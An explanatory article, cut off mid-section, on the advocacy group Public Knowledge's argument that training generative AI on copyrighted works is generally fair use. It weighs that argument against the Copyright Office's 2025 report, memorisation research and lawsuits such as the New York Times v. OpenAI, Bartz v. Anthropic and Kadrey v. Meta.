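# Public Knowledge's position on copyright and AI training data

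## Public Knowledge, fair use and the Copyright Office's inquiry

Public Knowledge, a consumer-advocacy group in Washington, D.C., holds that developers may generally train generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or sound) on copyrighted works without the owners' permission. An output can still infringe copyright if it is too similar to a protected work, and the group thinks existing law can handle those cases. It opposes new copyright legislation as a remedy for any harm AI does to creators' incomes.

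Many authors and news publishers consider the training itself unlawful, and US courts have not settled the question. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked a federal court in New York for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*.

### The group and its people

David Bollier, Gigi Sohn and Laurie Racine founded Public Knowledge in 2001. Sohn ran it until 2013, Gene Kimmelman ran it until 2019, and Chris Lewis has been president since. Its staff work on copyright, competition in technology and telecommunications, and internet rules such as net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. They lobby Congress and federal agencies and file friend-of-the-court briefs.

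Garcia and Rose (2023), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, based much of their case for AI training on a 2015 ruling about Google's book scanning. Google had scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search inside them, and authors and publishers sued. A federal appeals court sided with Google, and Public Knowledge welcomed the decision as a "sweeping victory for fair use".

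Nicholas Garcia was policy counsel at the group when he co-wrote those comments with Meredith Rose, who is senior policy counsel. Copyright Society's *Meredith Rose* lists her fields as copyright, AI, free expression, licensing, fan cultures and the liability of online intermediaries. Patrick Gallaher explained the argument to the public in plain language in Public Knowledge's *Piracy vs. Fair Use*.

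### Copyright and the four fair use factors

US copyright gives an owner a limited set of exclusive rights: to reproduce the work, make derivative works from it (such as a translation or a film of a novel), distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. Anyone else who does one of these things needs permission or a legal excuse, but reading a book is not one of them. Copyright protects the way an author expresses ideas, facts and methods, not the ideas, facts and methods themselves, so a historian can take the facts from another's book but not the paragraphs.

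Fair use is the most flexible of the excuses. Section 107 of the Copyright Act names purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. In *Kelly v. Arriba* (2003) a search engine showed small thumbnails of a photographer's pictures; the court found this fair because the thumbnails helped people find images and did not serve as art.
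2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copying from a novel is harder to excuse than copying from a factual report.
3. The amount used. A reviewer who quotes a paragraph is on safer ground than one who reprints the chapter.
4. The effect on the market for the original. A free copy of a film that people watch instead of paying for it counts against the copier. A hostile review that puts people off buying a ticket does not.

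Lawyers call a use transformative when its purpose or character differs from the original's, and the first factor favours such uses. A judge weighs all four factors together on the facts of the case, and the party that copied the work must prove the defence.

The Google Books ruling shows that a use can be fair even when one factor appears to weigh against it. Google copied every book in full, but as Garcia and Rose recount, users saw only a few snippets, so the court judged the amount reasonable for the purpose. It found that purpose highly transformative because the search tool gave information about a book without replacing it. Google is a for-profit company, but it did not sell the scans or run advertisements beside the snippets. The court also said that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use", a line that Public Knowledge's critics quote more often than the group does.

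The word "generally" is an important qualifier in Public Knowledge's position because the fair use test depends on the facts of each case. A ruling on one company's use of books does not bind a court deciding on another company's use of songs.

### Dataset, training, deployment

Garcia and Rose divide the making of an AI system into dataset creation, model training and model deployment. Different parties often handle these stages, and each stage raises its own copyright question.

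Dataset creation means assembling the works from which a model will learn. Some compilers copy the works onto their own machines, while others only list where to find them. LAION-5B, a public dataset from the non-profit LAION, for example, is an index of links to images on the open web. The legal question is whether the compiler has copied protected works and, if so, whether fair use excuses the copying.

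A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. The weights start out random, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains. During training, software runs examples through the model, measures how far its results fall short and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the results. After enough repetitions, the model can produce a plausible next word or picture in response to new requests. Lawyers disagree about whether this process copies the works used as examples in a legally significant way, and about whether the finished weights in some sense contain those works.

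At deployment, a company connects the trained model to software that accepts a user's request, runs it through the weights and returns an output. This raises the familiar question of whether the output looks, reads or sounds too much like a protected work. A company may also fine-tune the model before or after release by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material.

Different parties handled each stage of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The non-profit LAION compiled the training dataset, researchers at a Munich university reportedly helped develop the model, and the for-profit company Stability AI commercialized it. By considering each stage separately, Public Knowledge can defend the non-profit and the university researchers regardless of how one judges the company. Critics could reply that a commercial developer could pay for the research and then benefit from its legal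 protection. Garcia and Rose accept that such funding may blur the line between research and commercial development, but they give more weight to whether the public can use the results.

Retrieval-augmented generation, now a common practice, fits the scheme poorly. The system fetches current documents when a user asks a question and uses them to write the answer. The Copyright Office's 2025 report treats this practice separately from training and from outputs. Public Knowledge's 2023 comments do not discuss it, but its later writing on news publishers does.

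### The inquiry of August 2023

The U.S. Copyright Office registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law, but it does not decide infringement suits. In early 2023 it began a study of AI, and in April and May it held four public listening sessions with nearly 90 speakers. On 30 August it published a formal request for comments, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023).

The notice covered four subjects: the use of copyrighted works in training, whether material made with AI can be copyrighted, who is liable when an AI output infringes, and outputs that imitate a person's identity or an artist's style. It contained 34 numbered questions, many with several parts. The Copyright Office asked how training works and whether a model can "unlearn" a work (Question 7), and when unlicensed training would be fair use (Question 8). It also asked whether developers should need creators'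 consent in advance or only have to respect objections, what kinds of licensing might work, and whether developers should have to disclose what they trained on.

The Office received more than 10,000 comments. It extended its original deadline of 18 October, and Public Knowledge filed on 30 October 2023. The group had already stated its position in "Generative AI is Disruptive, But More Copyright Isn't the Answer", an article that Hurst Associates shared on a blog on 18 September.

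The Office did not expect anyone to answer every question, and Garcia and Rose were selective. They argued at length that training is lawful and that copyright cannot fix the economics of creative work. They gave no separate answer to question 8.5, which asked whether to measure market harm by the effect on one work, all of an author's works, or a whole class of works. Which measure to use later became one of the main points of dispute in court. They discussed the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market harm, in two sentences. They also skipped the licensing questions, though they refer readers to an answer to question 13, on the economic effects of a licensing requirement, that the filing does not include. They went from question 20 to question 30, omitting the questions on liability for infringing outputs. The comments acknowledge that flaws in design and execution could produce infringement,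 but Public Knowledge stated the second half of its position, that outputs are where to look for infringement, much more clearly in what it published two years later.

### What the group published afterwards

Events that the 2025 posts mention make it possible to date them, two of them closely.

- Gallaher's *Piracy vs. Fair Use* belongs to the second half of 2025. He describes as recent the decisions in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two authors' suits in which federal judges ruled in June of that year. His main point is that downloading pirated books and training a model are separate acts, and that only the downloading deserves the name of piracy.
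- Part 1 of Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, on news publishers and AI companies, dates from August or the first days of September 2025. It opens with a Senate hearing on AI training and piracy, at which the law professor Edward Lee gave the testimony in Lee (2025) on 16 July, and it mentions a statement that Google made early in August. The post contains the plainest admission in the group's writing that memorisation, a model's close retention of parts of its training data, may lead to infringing outputs.
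- Part 2 of *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* dates from September 2025. At the time of writing, the judge in the Anthropic case had sent a proposed $1.5 billion settlement back for more work. His preliminary approval came before the end of the month, within the August to September period that Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives for these events.
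- On 26 September 2025 the group joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Internet Archive, library associations and Public.Resource.Org in an amicus brief, a filing by outsiders to a lawsuit, according to the Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025). They supported Ross Intelligence, a company that had used material from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service to build a rival legal research tool.

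The group's position has not changed since. In a spring 2026 news report reposted by Currier (2026), its president, Chris Lewis, said copyright law already offers "a really strong framework" for protecting artists.

### A "PR firm for Big Tech"?

David Newhoff, who writes the copyright blog The Illusion of More, answered Gallaher in *Public Knowledge Post on AI & Fair Use Misses the Mark*. Most of the reply is about law. He points out, for instance, that American judges have long used "piracy" to mean infringement in general, and that the word occurs thirteen times in an 1841 decision that shaped the fair use doctrine. Near the end he questions Public Knowledge's motive, writing that he cannot see why an organisation with that name would take such a position unless it is "still a PR firm for Big Tech".

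The "still" refers to an old dispute. In the conference transcript *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (Silicon Flatirons, 2026), a speaker recalled that the film studios' trade association had accused Gigi Sohn and others of being professional apologists for online theft. Sohn, then president of Public Knowledge, responded in a 2011 speech.

The group's own disclosures give the charge some support. According to Public Knowledge's *2023 Annual Giving From Major Supporters & Sponsors* (2025), Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop generative AI, each gave at least $100,000 in the year of the Copyright Office comments. OpenAI is not on that list, but in 2024 all four companies gave at that level, for a combined total of at least $400,000. The true figure could be much higher, because the group publishes only the minimum for each giving band and leaves out donors who ask for anonymity.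 In March 2023, Public Knowledge's board also included a manager from Microsoft.

However, Public Knowledge reports that charitable foundations supply most of its revenue and that it caps any one company's gifts at 10 percent of its annual budget, though this does not limit the technology industry's combined giving. Its donors also include businesses and workers with copyrights to protect. In 2024, Netflix gave at least $100,000, Disney at least $10,000 and the Writers Guild of America West, the screenwriters' union, at least $5,000. Public Knowledge was already defending mass digitisation in 2015, years before OpenAI offered a chatbot.

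Public Knowledge's record is probably better evidence of whether donors influence it than its accounts are. After the Justice Department won its case against Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta declined to include two remedies. One would have made Google let publishers keep their pages out of AI training without losing their place in search results, and the other would have forbidden exclusive deals for publishers' content. Public Knowledge was openly disappointed on both counts, even though Google was one of its largest corporate donors. Garcia and Rose also asked for public disclosure of full training datasets, with an exception for sensitive data. This would be very unwelcome to the companies, whose "considerable secrecy" they complained of in the same filing.

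On copyright, though, the group and the industry usually want the same result. Public Knowledge opposed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill to let news publishers bargain jointly with digital platforms for payment. In the Ross appeal, technology trade groups filed their own brief supporting the same side as Public Knowledge, according to MediaPost's *Tech Groups Side Against Thomson Reuters In AI Copyright Battle*. By March 2026, Public Knowledge had joined two such groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, on the Library Copyright Alliance's *Emmerich v. Particle Media Amicus Brief* (2026). Chamber of Progress had given Public Knowledge at least $5,000 in 2023. None of this proves that money bought the group's position, and its quarrels with Google make it hard to see the group as working for the industry. Still, these ties are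 reason enough to judge its legal argument on the merits and give no extra credit for the "public interest" label.

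## Why Public Knowledge says training is lawful

Garcia and Rose argued in 2023 that creating a dataset is generally fair use, and that training a model infringes no right and so needs no defence. In case a court disagreed about training, they also argued that it would pass the four-factor test for fair use.

### Datasets, Google Books and Sega

Garcia and Rose's main precedent for datasets was the Google Books ruling, which let Google copy whole books for a new purpose. They see training datasets the same way, because the works are included for machine learning and nobody downloads the dataset to read them. They do not mention another part of Google's service that resembles AI training more closely than the search tool does. It let people look up how often a word appeared across the whole collection in different periods, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court considered this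 purpose transformative too.

The other precedent is *Sega v. Accolade*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 1992. Accolade copied Sega's software and took it apart to learn what a game needed to run on Sega's Genesis console, then wrote its own games for the console. The court held that the copying was fair, and Garcia and Rose conclude that copying a work to understand it can be lawful when the end product does not infringe. Gallaher, in his 2025 post for Public Knowledge, adds *Sony v. Connectix*, about a program for playing PlayStation games on a personal computer. The same appeals court decided that case in 2000, not 2003 as he writes, and called the program only "modestly transformative".

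Both game cases involved software, and the companies had to copy code to reach functional parts that copyright does not protect. A developer who trains a model on novels wants it to learn from the prose itself. The Copyright Office drew this distinction in 2025. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the New York court hearing the OpenAI cases that those cases differ materially from both Google Books and the reverse-engineering rulings. Google Books is the better precedent for Public Knowledge because it involved expressive works, although Google's service helped readers find books and did not generate new ones.

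Even a dataset that only lists links to images, like LAION-5B, involves copying them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, LAION's developers downloaded the images and then discarded them, and anyone who trains on the list has to download them again.

### Training as a kind of reading

In the 2023 comments, Garcia and Rose argue that training "need not even be considered through fair use analysis". They compare training to reading a book or looking at a photograph, neither of which needs permission, and say that a model takes only ideas, patterns and functional elements from each work. They cite *Baker v. Selden*, an 1880 case in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not cover the system.

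A computer has to copy a work to process it, though, and reproduction is one of the owner's exclusive rights. Garcia and Rose answered that training does not inherently require lasting copies. The law leaves some room for this argument, because a copy counts only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". In 2008 an appeals court found that a buffer holding each piece of a television programme for no more than 1.2 seconds did not make such a copy. But another appeals court had ruled in 1993 that software did count as a copy when it was loaded into a computer's memory long enough for a technician to diagnose errors.

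In practice, training is not much like the television buffer. The U.S. Copyright Office found that developers download the dataset and copy it to fast storage before training begins, then load the works in batches.

Gallaher's post for Public Knowledge drops the claim that training needs no defence. He writes that training "almost always requires making temporary copies" and defends the copying as transformative. He relies on fair use alone and does not argue that these copies are too brief to count legally, although a temporary copy may be.

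This is a large concession. If training infringed no right, a developer could win without the court considering markets, pirated sources or what the model produces. Under fair use, the developer has to prove the defence, and the court can consider all three. Comparing training to reading may still help show that training has a new purpose, but it no longer settles the case. The Copyright Office found the comparison weak even on that point. It said that a student cannot copy every book in a library in order to learn, and that people remember works imperfectly, whereas training starts from perfect copies.

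### The four factors

On the first factor, Garcia and Rose argue that developers copy works to extract patterns and build something new, not to offer the works for enjoyment. They add that many projects are academic or open-source. The second factor usually favours the owners of creative works, but they give it little weight because training extracts patterns, not expression. On the third, they accept that developers may use entire works and compare this with Google's scans and Accolade's copying. They say the public does not get the whole work back, because the model "retains nothing of the training data". On the market, they say a model does not replace the works and may even help by giving people new ways to interact with content. Gallaher likewise says people do not use an AI system as a substitute for buying the latest novel.

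Public Knowledge's argument on the first factor is its strongest. The U.S. Copyright Office agreed that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative. It contrasted copies of the detective novel *The Big Sleep* with a language model that can translate emails and correct grammar. But it rejected the idea that training ignores expression, because language models learn how writers choose and arrange words over whole documents, and developers of image models pick attractive pictures to get attractive results. That weakens the group's answer on the second factor. The group's answer on the third depends on whether a model retains nothing.

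### The storage argument

Garcia and Rose supported that claim by comparing the size of a model with the size of its training data. They were responding to artists who had sued the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and who described training as storing images in compressed form. Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 GB, while the images in its training dataset, LAION-2B, take up about 80,000 GB.

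80,000 GB ÷ 4 GB = 20,000

The weights are therefore 1/20,000 the size of the images. If the dataset holds about two billion images, as its name suggests, the average image takes up 40 kilobytes and the weights have room for two bytes per image, enough for two letters of plain text. No compression could fit a recognisable picture into two bytes, so the model cannot contain all the images.

But two bytes is an average, and a model need not divide its capacity equally among images. A thousand images at their full file size would take up 40 megabytes, or 1 percent of the weights, but make up only one in two million of the images in the dataset. The calculation gives the same result whether a model has memorised a thousand pictures or none. Duplicates make memorisation more likely, according to research that the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed, so a famous picture with many copies online is at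 greater risk than an obscure one. Larger models and repeated training on the same example also seem to increase the risk.

Another reason Garcia and Rose gave is that, "in an ideal model", the system could not reliably reproduce anything from its training. Developers do want this, but courts have to judge the models that developers actually release.

### What researchers have extracted

Image generators do sometimes reproduce a training picture. In the Copyright Office's example, a model prompted only with the name "Ann Graham Lotz" returned a near-identical copy of a portrait from its training data. Developers train this kind of model by adding random noise to pictures and having the model predict the noise, as *Finding DoRI* (2025) explains. The trained model then generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) offers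 a theoretical account, supported by experiments, of how this process can lead to memorisation. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points to the system's numerical encoding of the prompt as a cause.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) provides more striking evidence on books. Researchers tested models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model passages from throughout a book and measured how likely it was to continue with the exact words that followed. Meta's Llama 3 and later models had memorised some books about ten times as heavily as the researchers' worst-case estimates. Books by J.K. Rowling, J.R.R. Tolkien and George R.R. Martin were among those that yielded large amounts of text. Because this method supplies real text for each small piece it recovers, the researchers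 also tried a harder test. They gave a model a single passage from a heavily memorised book and let it continue from its own output, and it reconstructed the book.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that a downloaded model may lack. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked four commercial models to continue a book and measured how much of it they reproduced nearly word for word. The highest share was 95.8 percent of one book, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. That model reproduced at least 94 percent of two books still in copyright. But the researchers tested eleven such books, and most of the experiments recovered 10 percent or less.

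These results disprove the 2023 claim that a model retains nothing, at least for some models and some works. The researchers were trying to extract copied text, so the results do not show that ordinary chatbot users often receive it. Gallaher's statement for Public Knowledge that near-verbatim copying "can happen through substantial effort" fits the evidence better, but his post still repeats the claim that the final model does not preserve the original works.

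Memorisation also creates a legal problem that Public Knowledge does not address when it separates lawful training from infringing outputs. The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned that if a model can produce a work the user did not supply, its weights must contain that work in some form. Copying the weights could then infringe, even if the copier had no part in the training. In 2024 the judge in the artists' case let such a claim go forward against a company that had only downloaded and used a trained model. A chatbot's operator can filter its outputs, but filtering does not remove copies from weights that people download and run themselves. The Office thinks copying the weights does not infringe a work's copyright if the model has not memorised that work.

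### The Copyright Office's report

The Office released its report in May 2025 as a "pre-publication version". It found that many uses of works in training are likely to be transformative. It said that whether a use is fair depends on which works a developer used, where they came from, what the model is for and how well the developer controls its outputs. The Office concluded that a model for research or analysis is unlikely to replace the works it was trained on, but that commercial use of "vast troves" of works to make competing expressive content goes beyond established fair use, especially if the developer got the works illegally.

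President Trump fired the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, almost immediately, according to Axios' *AI copyright report sparks new fight* (2025). Public Knowledge condemned the dismissal as lawless. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order that let her stay in office, and she might now publish the report formally, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report*. Whether or not she does, the report does not bind the courts, and the government is divided on the question. The Justice Department has filed a brief supporting fair use for training in the OpenAI litigation, as Mike Masnick wrote in September 2026 in Techdirt's *Fair use* section.

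Public Knowledge defended Perlmutter's job but not her report's reasoning. *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* agrees with the report that existing law can deal with AI training and that Congress should wait for the courts. It also calls the report's description of training "extremely useful (and accurate)". That description includes the evidence on memorisation, which is hard to reconcile with what Public Knowledge told the Office in 2023.

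One of the group's objections concerns *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a print of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph. The Court judged the foundation's licensing of the print to a magazine, not Warhol's creation of it decades earlier, and found that the licence served much the same purpose as the photograph. The Office inferred that courts should look beyond training to a model's intended use. Public Knowledge replied that different people often train, adapt and use a model. Researchers have adapted Meta's Llama to identify signs of cancer, and the group asks whether someone else's decision to use a model to make competing works could make the original training unfair in retrospect. The objection is serious where a developer gives its model away, but it has less force against a company such as OpenAI, which trains its models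 and sells access to them itself.

### Market dilution

The report's most disputed idea is market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI works can harm the market for the originals even if none of them copies anything. The U.S. Copyright Office argued that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model learned from. It admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but pointed out that the statute refers to the "effect" on the market without limiting what kind. It also cited a musician who allegedly collected more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. That example is weak support for the theory, because fake streams would divert royalties no matter who wrote the songs.

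Public Knowledge called dilution a "fringe theory" that turns copyright into protection from competition. It pointed out that creative writing students read novels and may later publish competing books, and nobody thinks this infringes. Precedent offers the group some support. In *Sega*, the court said that the fourth factor does not count against a use that simply lets the copier enter the market for works of the same type. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, goes further and calls the Office's theory unconstitutional.

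The Office responds to the student example by pointing to speed and scale, since no writing class can produce thousands of novels in a week. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* found a version of the market dilution theory persuasive. Mass Law Blog explains that, in his view, training can harm authors even if the model never repeats their prose. Matthew Sag, a law professor who thinks training is highly transformative, takes a position between the two. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he says that copyright belongs to individuals and is a poor fit for this kind of collective harm, but that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in some circumstances. The older case law better supports Public Knowledge, but its heading "Market Dilution Is Not A Thing" is too confident about a theory that a federal judge has taken up.

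### Lawful access

The Office also thought that knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use "without being determinative". Public Knowledge called this a "nonsense assertion". It argued that a developer with the owner's permission would not need fair use, and that publishers' contracts and digital locks often forbid uses that the law allows.

The first of these arguments confuses access with permission to copy. Someone who buys a novel has lawful access to it but no licence to reproduce it, and may still need to rely on fair use to copy it. The point about contracts and locks is better, because a strict rule could let publishers abolish fair use by forbidding it in their terms. Public Knowledge adds that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets people break digital locks for an approved fair use. Approval matters because the law generally forbids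 breaking locks, and the Copyright Office reviews proposed exemptions every three years.

The precedents conflict, but some support the Office, contrary to the group's claim that none do. In 1985 the Supreme Court thought it relevant that a magazine had knowingly used a "purloined manuscript", and in 1992 an appeals court said that a person needs an authorised copy to claim fair use. But the Supreme Court doubted in 2021 that bad faith matters, and an appeals court had earlier let Google rely on fair use for thumbnails of images from infringing websites. Sag accepts that lawful access may be relevant to market harm in some circumstances. Public Knowledge can fairly say that a pirated source does not automatically make training unlawful, but the Office never said that it did.

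### Newhoff's objections

David Newhoff's reply to Gallaher on The Illusion of More questions whether anyone can defend AI training as a whole. He writes that fair use "defies generalization" and that a ruling about one company's use of books probably predicts almost nothing about a music or image generator. He also complains that Gallaher gives only one sentence to why training is transformative. Newhoff argues that search engines help people find works, while many generative products exist to make works without authors, which defeats the purpose of copyright.

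His first objection holds against the unqualified statements in Gallaher's post and the 2023 heading that calls AI training "a fair use". It is weaker against the group's considered position, because the group's reply to the Office accepts that fair use is decided case by case. His second objection is too broad as a general rule. People also use language models for translation, grammar and research, and the *Sega* court found copying fair even though it led to competing games.

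The objection is much stronger against a system that uses existing songs to make new ones. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that training a model on sound recordings to generate new ones targets the same market and listeners, and it called such uses "at best, modestly transformative". The Office would consider the purpose more transformative if a developer used the same model to remove distortion from recordings.

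## Infringing outputs and the lawsuits

A company that trains a music generator lawfully can still sell a song that copies someone else's. Public Knowledge wants courts to handle that song like any other, by comparing it with the original. In Public Knowledge's post on piracy, Gallaher writes that "an infringing output is just that – infringing", and that courts need not examine the "guts of training" or judge a whole model to deal with one infringing output.

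Under long-standing rules, the copyright owner has to show that someone copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected expression. Intent does not matter, so a company can infringe without knowing what its model will produce, although it can still plead fair use. Under Public Knowledge's rule, a court that found infringement could award damages for the copied song but would take no action against the training.

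The rule leaves open who infringed. If a user gets a chatbot to reproduce a novel, the user has arguably made the copy, and the company may only have helped. Neither Public Knowledge's 2023 comments nor Gallaher's post addresses this question.

### Four answers about one news story

Suppose a newspaper publishes a 2,000-word investigation of a city's ferry contracts, and a reader asks a chatbot about it.

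Public Knowledge holds that a chatbot's output infringes if it recites half an article word for word, unless some unusual fact makes it fair use. Part 1 of its series on news publishers accepts that memorisation may lead to such copies.

The reader might instead ask for a new story about bus contracts in the style of the paper's best-known reporter. Copyright does not protect a writer's style. Gallaher describes learning how words follow one another as extracting statistical information, which he considers lawful. An imitation that copies no passages should therefore be lawful too.

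A summary is harder to judge. The chatbot may report that the city overpaid, because nobody owns that fact. But a summary can follow the article's structure, quotations and phrasing so closely that few people would still need the article. In Part 2 of the series, Public Knowledge mentions that publishers are suing over "substitutional summaries", but it does not say when a summary infringes.

Two federal judges in New York declined to dismiss claims of this kind in late 2025. Judge Sidney Stein held that a jury could find ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. Judge Colleen McMahon let news publishers sue the AI company Cohere over summaries that allegedly kept the tone and structure of their articles. A novelist has a stronger claim than a news publisher because copyright can protect an invented plot but not facts such as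 the ferry contracts.

The fourth possibility is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches a fresh copy of the ferry article and uses it to write an answer. Part 1 explains the technique and why publishers fear it, but does not say whether it is fair use. The group's defence of training is hard to extend to retrieval. Developers train on the ferry story to get general patterns from it and millions of other texts, whereas a retrieval system copies the story for its information about ferries, which is also why a subscriber reads it.

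A one-line answer with a link would resemble Google's book snippets, while a full account that saves the reader a visit to the newspaper looks much more like a substitute for the article. Penske, which publishes entertainment news, has sued Google over the AI answers at the top of its search results, so courts may have to distinguish between the two before Public Knowledge does.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

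The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023. It accused them of copying millions of its articles to train their models, and of giving users answers that repeated or closely summarised its journalism. Some of those answers came from Microsoft's Bing search engine, which retrieved Times articles when users asked questions. The newspaper also complained that the companies had removed copyright notices and that the chatbots had attributed false statements to it. It asked for billions of dollars and the destruction of any models and training datasets that contained its work.

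Public Knowledge views the New York Times lawsuit as two cases, one over copied articles in a model's outputs and one over training. On this view, the Times could win damages for the copied articles and still lose on training, and a court would have no reason to order the model destroyed.

The Times's main evidence on outputs was an exhibit with 100 examples from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The newspaper had given the model the openings of articles, and the model had continued with long passages nearly identical to the originals.

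OpenAI replied in a January 2024 blog post that training was fair use and that "regurgitation" was a rare bug it was working to fix. It added that the articles seemed to be years old and copied across many other websites, which would make memorisation more likely. In February it told the court that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. The Times answered that it had only used the products to look for evidence of copying.

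The number of attempts matters much more to market harm than to whether the result is a copy, because few people would go to such trouble to avoid paying for a subscription. OpenAI has a better argument about who made the copy, since the Times itself supplied the first lines of each article. Ordinary use may provide better evidence, and in January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

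In April 2025 a panel of federal judges sent authors' suits against OpenAI from California to New York and combined them with the Times's case and others for pretrial work. Stein took charge of all twelve suits. That month he dismissed some of the news publishers' secondary claims but let the main copyright claims go ahead, including one that would make OpenAI responsible for infringement by ChatGPT's users.

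OpenAI's September 2026 motion put the fair use question before Stein. Outsiders filed 56 amicus briefs, and the Justice Department sided with OpenAI on training in a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views in a case to which it is not a party. The statement does not bind Stein, who had not yet ruled on the question in December 2026.

Public Knowledge discussed the news publishers' suits as a group in Part 2, when they made up about a dozen of the 48 US cases that copyright owners had brought against AI companies. It suggested that publishers might focus on infringing outputs, market substitution, or how developers got past paywalls. Public Knowledge welcomed that possibility because it would "appropriately direct the focus away from model training". The Times has challenged both training and outputs, and a ruling in its favor on training would directly contradict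 Public Knowledge's position.

### Pirated books: Bartz and Kadrey

Gallaher cites as support two California decisions from June 2025, which he says "affirmed that AI training is a transformative fair use". His description fits the first decision but fits the second poorly.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It had also bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that both the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use. He did not extend that ruling to the permanent library Anthropic had built from pirated copies, and he ordered a trial over those copies.

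Alsup reached this result while assuming that the models had memorised the authors' books. This helps Public Knowledge, because at least one judge has found training fair even if the weights contain copies. But the authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user an infringing passage, and Alsup said they would have had a different case if it had.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors whose books the company had taken from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. He agreed that the training was highly transformative. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words from one of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. But Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because the models could flood the market with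 competing works. Meta won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of such harm and, in Chhabria's words, "made the wrong arguments".

Public Knowledge's Part 2 is more careful than Gallaher and limits the finding of fair use to "the situations analyzed in the cases". Its summary of the rulings still omits Chhabria's warning. A few paragraphs later it mentions that publishers may claim that outputs "flood the market", but not that Chhabria expected this argument to win often. Alsup rejected the argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison.

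The group also concludes from the two decisions that copyright owners have no legal right to a licensing market. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, because no fee is lost if the copier doesn't need a licence. But they were trial judges, so their reasoning does not bind other courts. Four months earlier, the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* had counted harm to a potential market for AI training data.

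Part 2 undermines the group's own rule on outputs by saying that outputs substantially similar to the training data "might change the fair use analysis". That is a sensible reading of Alsup, but it means a court cannot always judge an output without also considering the training. If a model regularly reproduces novels, those outputs are evidence about why the developer copied the novels and how the copying affected sales. Gallaher's separation of outputs from training therefore works best when copied outputs are rare.

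Public Knowledge's post says that in both cases, using pirated books did not prevent training from being fair use, but that the companies could be liable for acquiring and keeping the books. This is right about Anthropic, but Chhabria held that Meta's downloading was also fair use because its purpose was to train the models. The remaining claim was that Meta had distributed books to others, since the file-sharing software it used can upload pieces of a file while downloading it. So the judges disagreed about whether downloading pirated books, which Gallaher calls piracy "plain and simple", is fair use when it is done to train a model.

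Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It was willing to pay so much because a court can award damages of at least $750 for each infringed work in an ordinary case, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

500,000 × $750 = $375 million

500,000 × $150,000 = $75 billion

Anthropic paid four times the ordinary minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. Alsup sent the proposal back once, then gave it preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up only claims over its past conduct and kept any claims over infringing outputs.

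The settlement supports Public Knowledge's distinction between piracy and training, because the payment was for the pirated library and Alsup's ruling on training stood. It also shows the distinction's limits in practice, since developers have often trained on pirated books, and a company that wins on training may still owe a very large sum for how it got the books.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Public Knowledge filed a brief on appeal in only one of these disputes, and its side lost. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld a ruling against the legal research company Ross Intelligence. It was the first decision on AI training by a US appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

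Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, adds headnotes to court opinions. Each is an editor's short summary of one point of law, linked to the passage it summarises. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer a plain-language legal question with passages from the opinions themselves, which nobody owns. It had about ten million opinions but needed examples of good and bad answers.

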